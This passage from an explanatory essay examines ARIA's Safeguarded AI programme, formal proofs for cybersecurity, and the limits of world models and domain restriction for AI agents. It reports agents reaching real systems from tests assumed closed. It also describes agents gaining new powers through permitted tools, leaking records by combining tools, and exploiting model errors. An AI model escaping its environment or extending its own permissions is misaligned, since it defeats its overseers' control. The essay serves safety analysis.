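The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, is trying to develop this approach through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme started in 2024 with a plan for a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. A procurement notice from ARIA listed energy systems, infectious diseases, weather and climate, aircraft and spacecraft, and robots among people as possible applications. Nine British teams received contracts to prepare applications, according to the University of Oxford's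 *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why he had cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning. General AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later also dropped the second phase of work on physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus.

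Restricting one agent's domain does little to reduce the risks from other agents that anyone can use without such a restriction. According to the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, ARIA had hoped that demonstrating a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service might persuade developers not to make high-risk models openly available. It now considers that hope disproved. Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

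These explanations concern the pace and spread of AI. ARIA does not report that its teams tried to model energy grids or clinical trials and failed, so the change of plan is weak evidence about whether such models can work.

The current work focuses on software that attackers might target, including systems that protect critical infrastructure, operating systems, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) is a £20 million call for proposals from teams that would use AI to build such components with machine-checked proofs. Each eight-week cycle includes six weeks of building and verification, one week of attacks by an independent team, and one week of review. As of November 2026, ARIA was still accepting proposals and had not announced the successful teams, according to a later version of the *Safeguarded AI* web page. The programme is due to end in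 late 2027.

Cybersecurity suits formal proof better than a care home does, because people wrote the software being modelled. ARIA's call describes the attack surface of "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to a system, as bounded and in principle fully characterisable. A small proof checker can confirm a proof regardless of how it was found, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

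Proofs of this kind used to take a lot of work. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, general language models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in one programming language but only 27 per cent in another.

Even complete success would leave many attacks possible. The proofs cover only what ARIA defines as pure cyber, which excludes deception of staff, wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. The specifications may also omit something, which is why ARIA wants a separate team to attack each system.

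### Can anyone model people or biology well enough?

Critics of the world-model approach argue that the most useful domains involve people, living cells or both, which nobody can model well enough to guarantee safety. Restricting the domain can answer some of this criticism but not all of it, as a medical example shows.

Suppose an agent controls a pump that delivers a drug at a constant rate $R$. In a simple model, the concentration in the patient's blood settles at

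$$C = \frac{R}{K},$$

where $K$ is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug per hour. The drug works above 10 mg per litre and is dangerous above 20. If $K$ varies between 2 and 10 litres per hour among patients, the highest rate that is safe for all of them is 40 mg per hour. But a patient who clears 10 litres per hour would then have only 4 mg per litre in the blood, too little for the drug to work.

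The developer could restrict the agent to patients with a measured $K$ between 6 and 10. At 120 mg per hour, their concentrations would all be between 12 and 20 mg per litre, so the drug would be safe and effective for everyone in the domain. A carmaker gets the same benefit from excluding ice.

However, $K$ can change. If a second medicine halves it from 6 to 3, the concentration rises to 40 mg per litre, twice the limit. The developer can exclude patients who take that medicine, but illness, diet or an unknown genetic difference might have a similar effect. Nobody has a complete list of such causes, and the proof about the pump does not help to find them.

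Learning the model from data does not remove this objection. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety. One reason is that an agent searches for plans its model rates highly, so it may select plans the model has rated wrongly. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dangerous but rated excellent by the model. If the agent compares 5,000 plans and the errors are independent, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one of those plans is dangerous but rated excellent.

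Dalrymple and colleagues, who support world models, would reply that the model needs only enough detail for the specification and the context of use, so a limit on drug concentration does not require a model of every cell. This is a good reply when one measurable quantity captures most of the danger, but someone still has to show that the omitted details cannot affect that quantity.

Ammann wants models that can represent two kinds of uncertainty, one with known probabilities and one without. She also proposes specifications that compare an AI's actions with doing nothing. If $H$ is a harmful outcome, such a specification could have the form

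$$P(H \mid \text{the AI acts}) \le P(H \mid \text{nobody acts}) + \varepsilon.$$

This avoids blaming a grid controller for blackouts that would have happened anyway. But it requires two predictions, and the second is about something nobody will observe if the AI acts.

Another reply is to check the model while the system runs. If regular blood tests showed the concentration rising faster than predicted, the pump could stop. This works if the problem develops slowly enough for a test to catch it, as with the margin for fog. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that keep improving their model as they act, while maintaining a simplified version that a program can verify. Researchers have shown parts of this separately, but the combination is still a proposal.

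For subjects such as epidemiology and ecology, Ammann wants AI to make scientific models clearer and easier to audit, and does not aim for certified autonomy. She suggests that verification may have to check a model's consistency instead of its correctness. She thereby concedes much of the critics' argument for those fields. The replies to the critics are stronger for machines and for biological processes with a few quantities that doctors can measure in time.

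### What a general agent can do to its own domain

A car does not make it rain, but an agent can change the conditions in which it works. Suppose the company also lets its payment agent correct suppliers' bank details. The agent still pays only approved suppliers, but it can now send their money to any account. To prevent this kind of growth, the developer has to show that the agent cannot use its permitted actions to gain new ones. If $\Pi(s)$ is the set of effects that the agent can bring about in a single step from state $s$, then

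$$\Pi(s') \subseteq \Pi(s)$$

should hold for every state $s'$ that it can reach from $s$. The developer can check this for a small set of payment tools. It is much harder for an agent that can write and run programs, because each new program is in effect a new tool.

Tools that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. An agent without email can still disclose customer records if it can read them and add entries to a calendar that outsiders can see. It might do this without any bad intention, because a task required it to tell somebody something. With 20 tools, there are 3.2 million sequences of five actions, and a designer who reviews the tools one at a time will miss most of them.

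In 2026 developers disclosed that agents had reached real systems from tests the developers had assumed were closed. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* describes one case. A built environment therefore needs evidence that its boundary is where the builder thinks it is. ARIA's verified components could help, since they include firewalls and software that isolates programs from one another. But ARIA sets aside some problems, including wrong configuration, and a proof about a firewall does not show that it has been connected correctly.

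People adapt to an agent as well. If suppliers learn that the company pays invoices below £500 automatically, a dishonest one can split a false bill for £2,000 into five of £400. The daily limit still holds, but an error rate measured on earlier invoices no longer applies, because the supplier now chooses invoices that will be paid automatically. The bound for the care robot has the same problem, because people can search for a wording that gets through, as they can with a chatbot.

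Dai and colleagues recommend testing decisions against an imagined opponent who chooses the worst conditions within a stated range. When people have a reason to exploit the agent, this gives better evidence than an average over past cases. The developer still has to choose the range, and the test can miss attacks outside it. For example, if the opponent can only change the amounts on invoices, the test won't cover splitting one invoice into several.

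### Building a narrow system instead

The company could avoid some of these problems by replacing the general agent with a conventional program that reads invoices in a fixed format and pays them. The payment limits would be the same, but the program could not write code, send messages or follow an instruction hidden in an invoice, so far less could go wrong if the limits failed. The program's behaviour would also be easier to model, because it has only a few possible actions and a programmer wrote the rules for choosing between them.

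The program handles fewer cases than a general agent would. Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a month, of which the program can process 800 and a general agent 950. If staff need six minutes for each remaining invoice, they spend 20 hours a month with the program and five with the agent. Saving 15 hours may not justify the extra work of securing the agent, but saving 1,500 hours at a company with a hundred times as many invoices might.

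A care home would lose more. A cart that carries water along a fixed route could have a safety contract much like our restricted car's, but it could not judge whether a resident seemed unwell, which was half of what the caregiver asked for. A developer could add a separate narrow system for each task, but would then have to analyse how the systems interact.

As a compromise for some tasks, ARIA's current plan has a general AI design a narrow system but not operate it. The AI could write the software for a firewall or a power controller along with a proof, and a small checker would accept or reject the result. For physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that developers would certify together. The general AI's own domain is then limited to producing designs that a program can check.

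People still have to write the specification and understand it well enough to notice what is missing. For a firewall, they can state which devices may connect to which others. The caregiver's request to check on a resident's wellbeing is much harder to state in a form that a proof checker can use.
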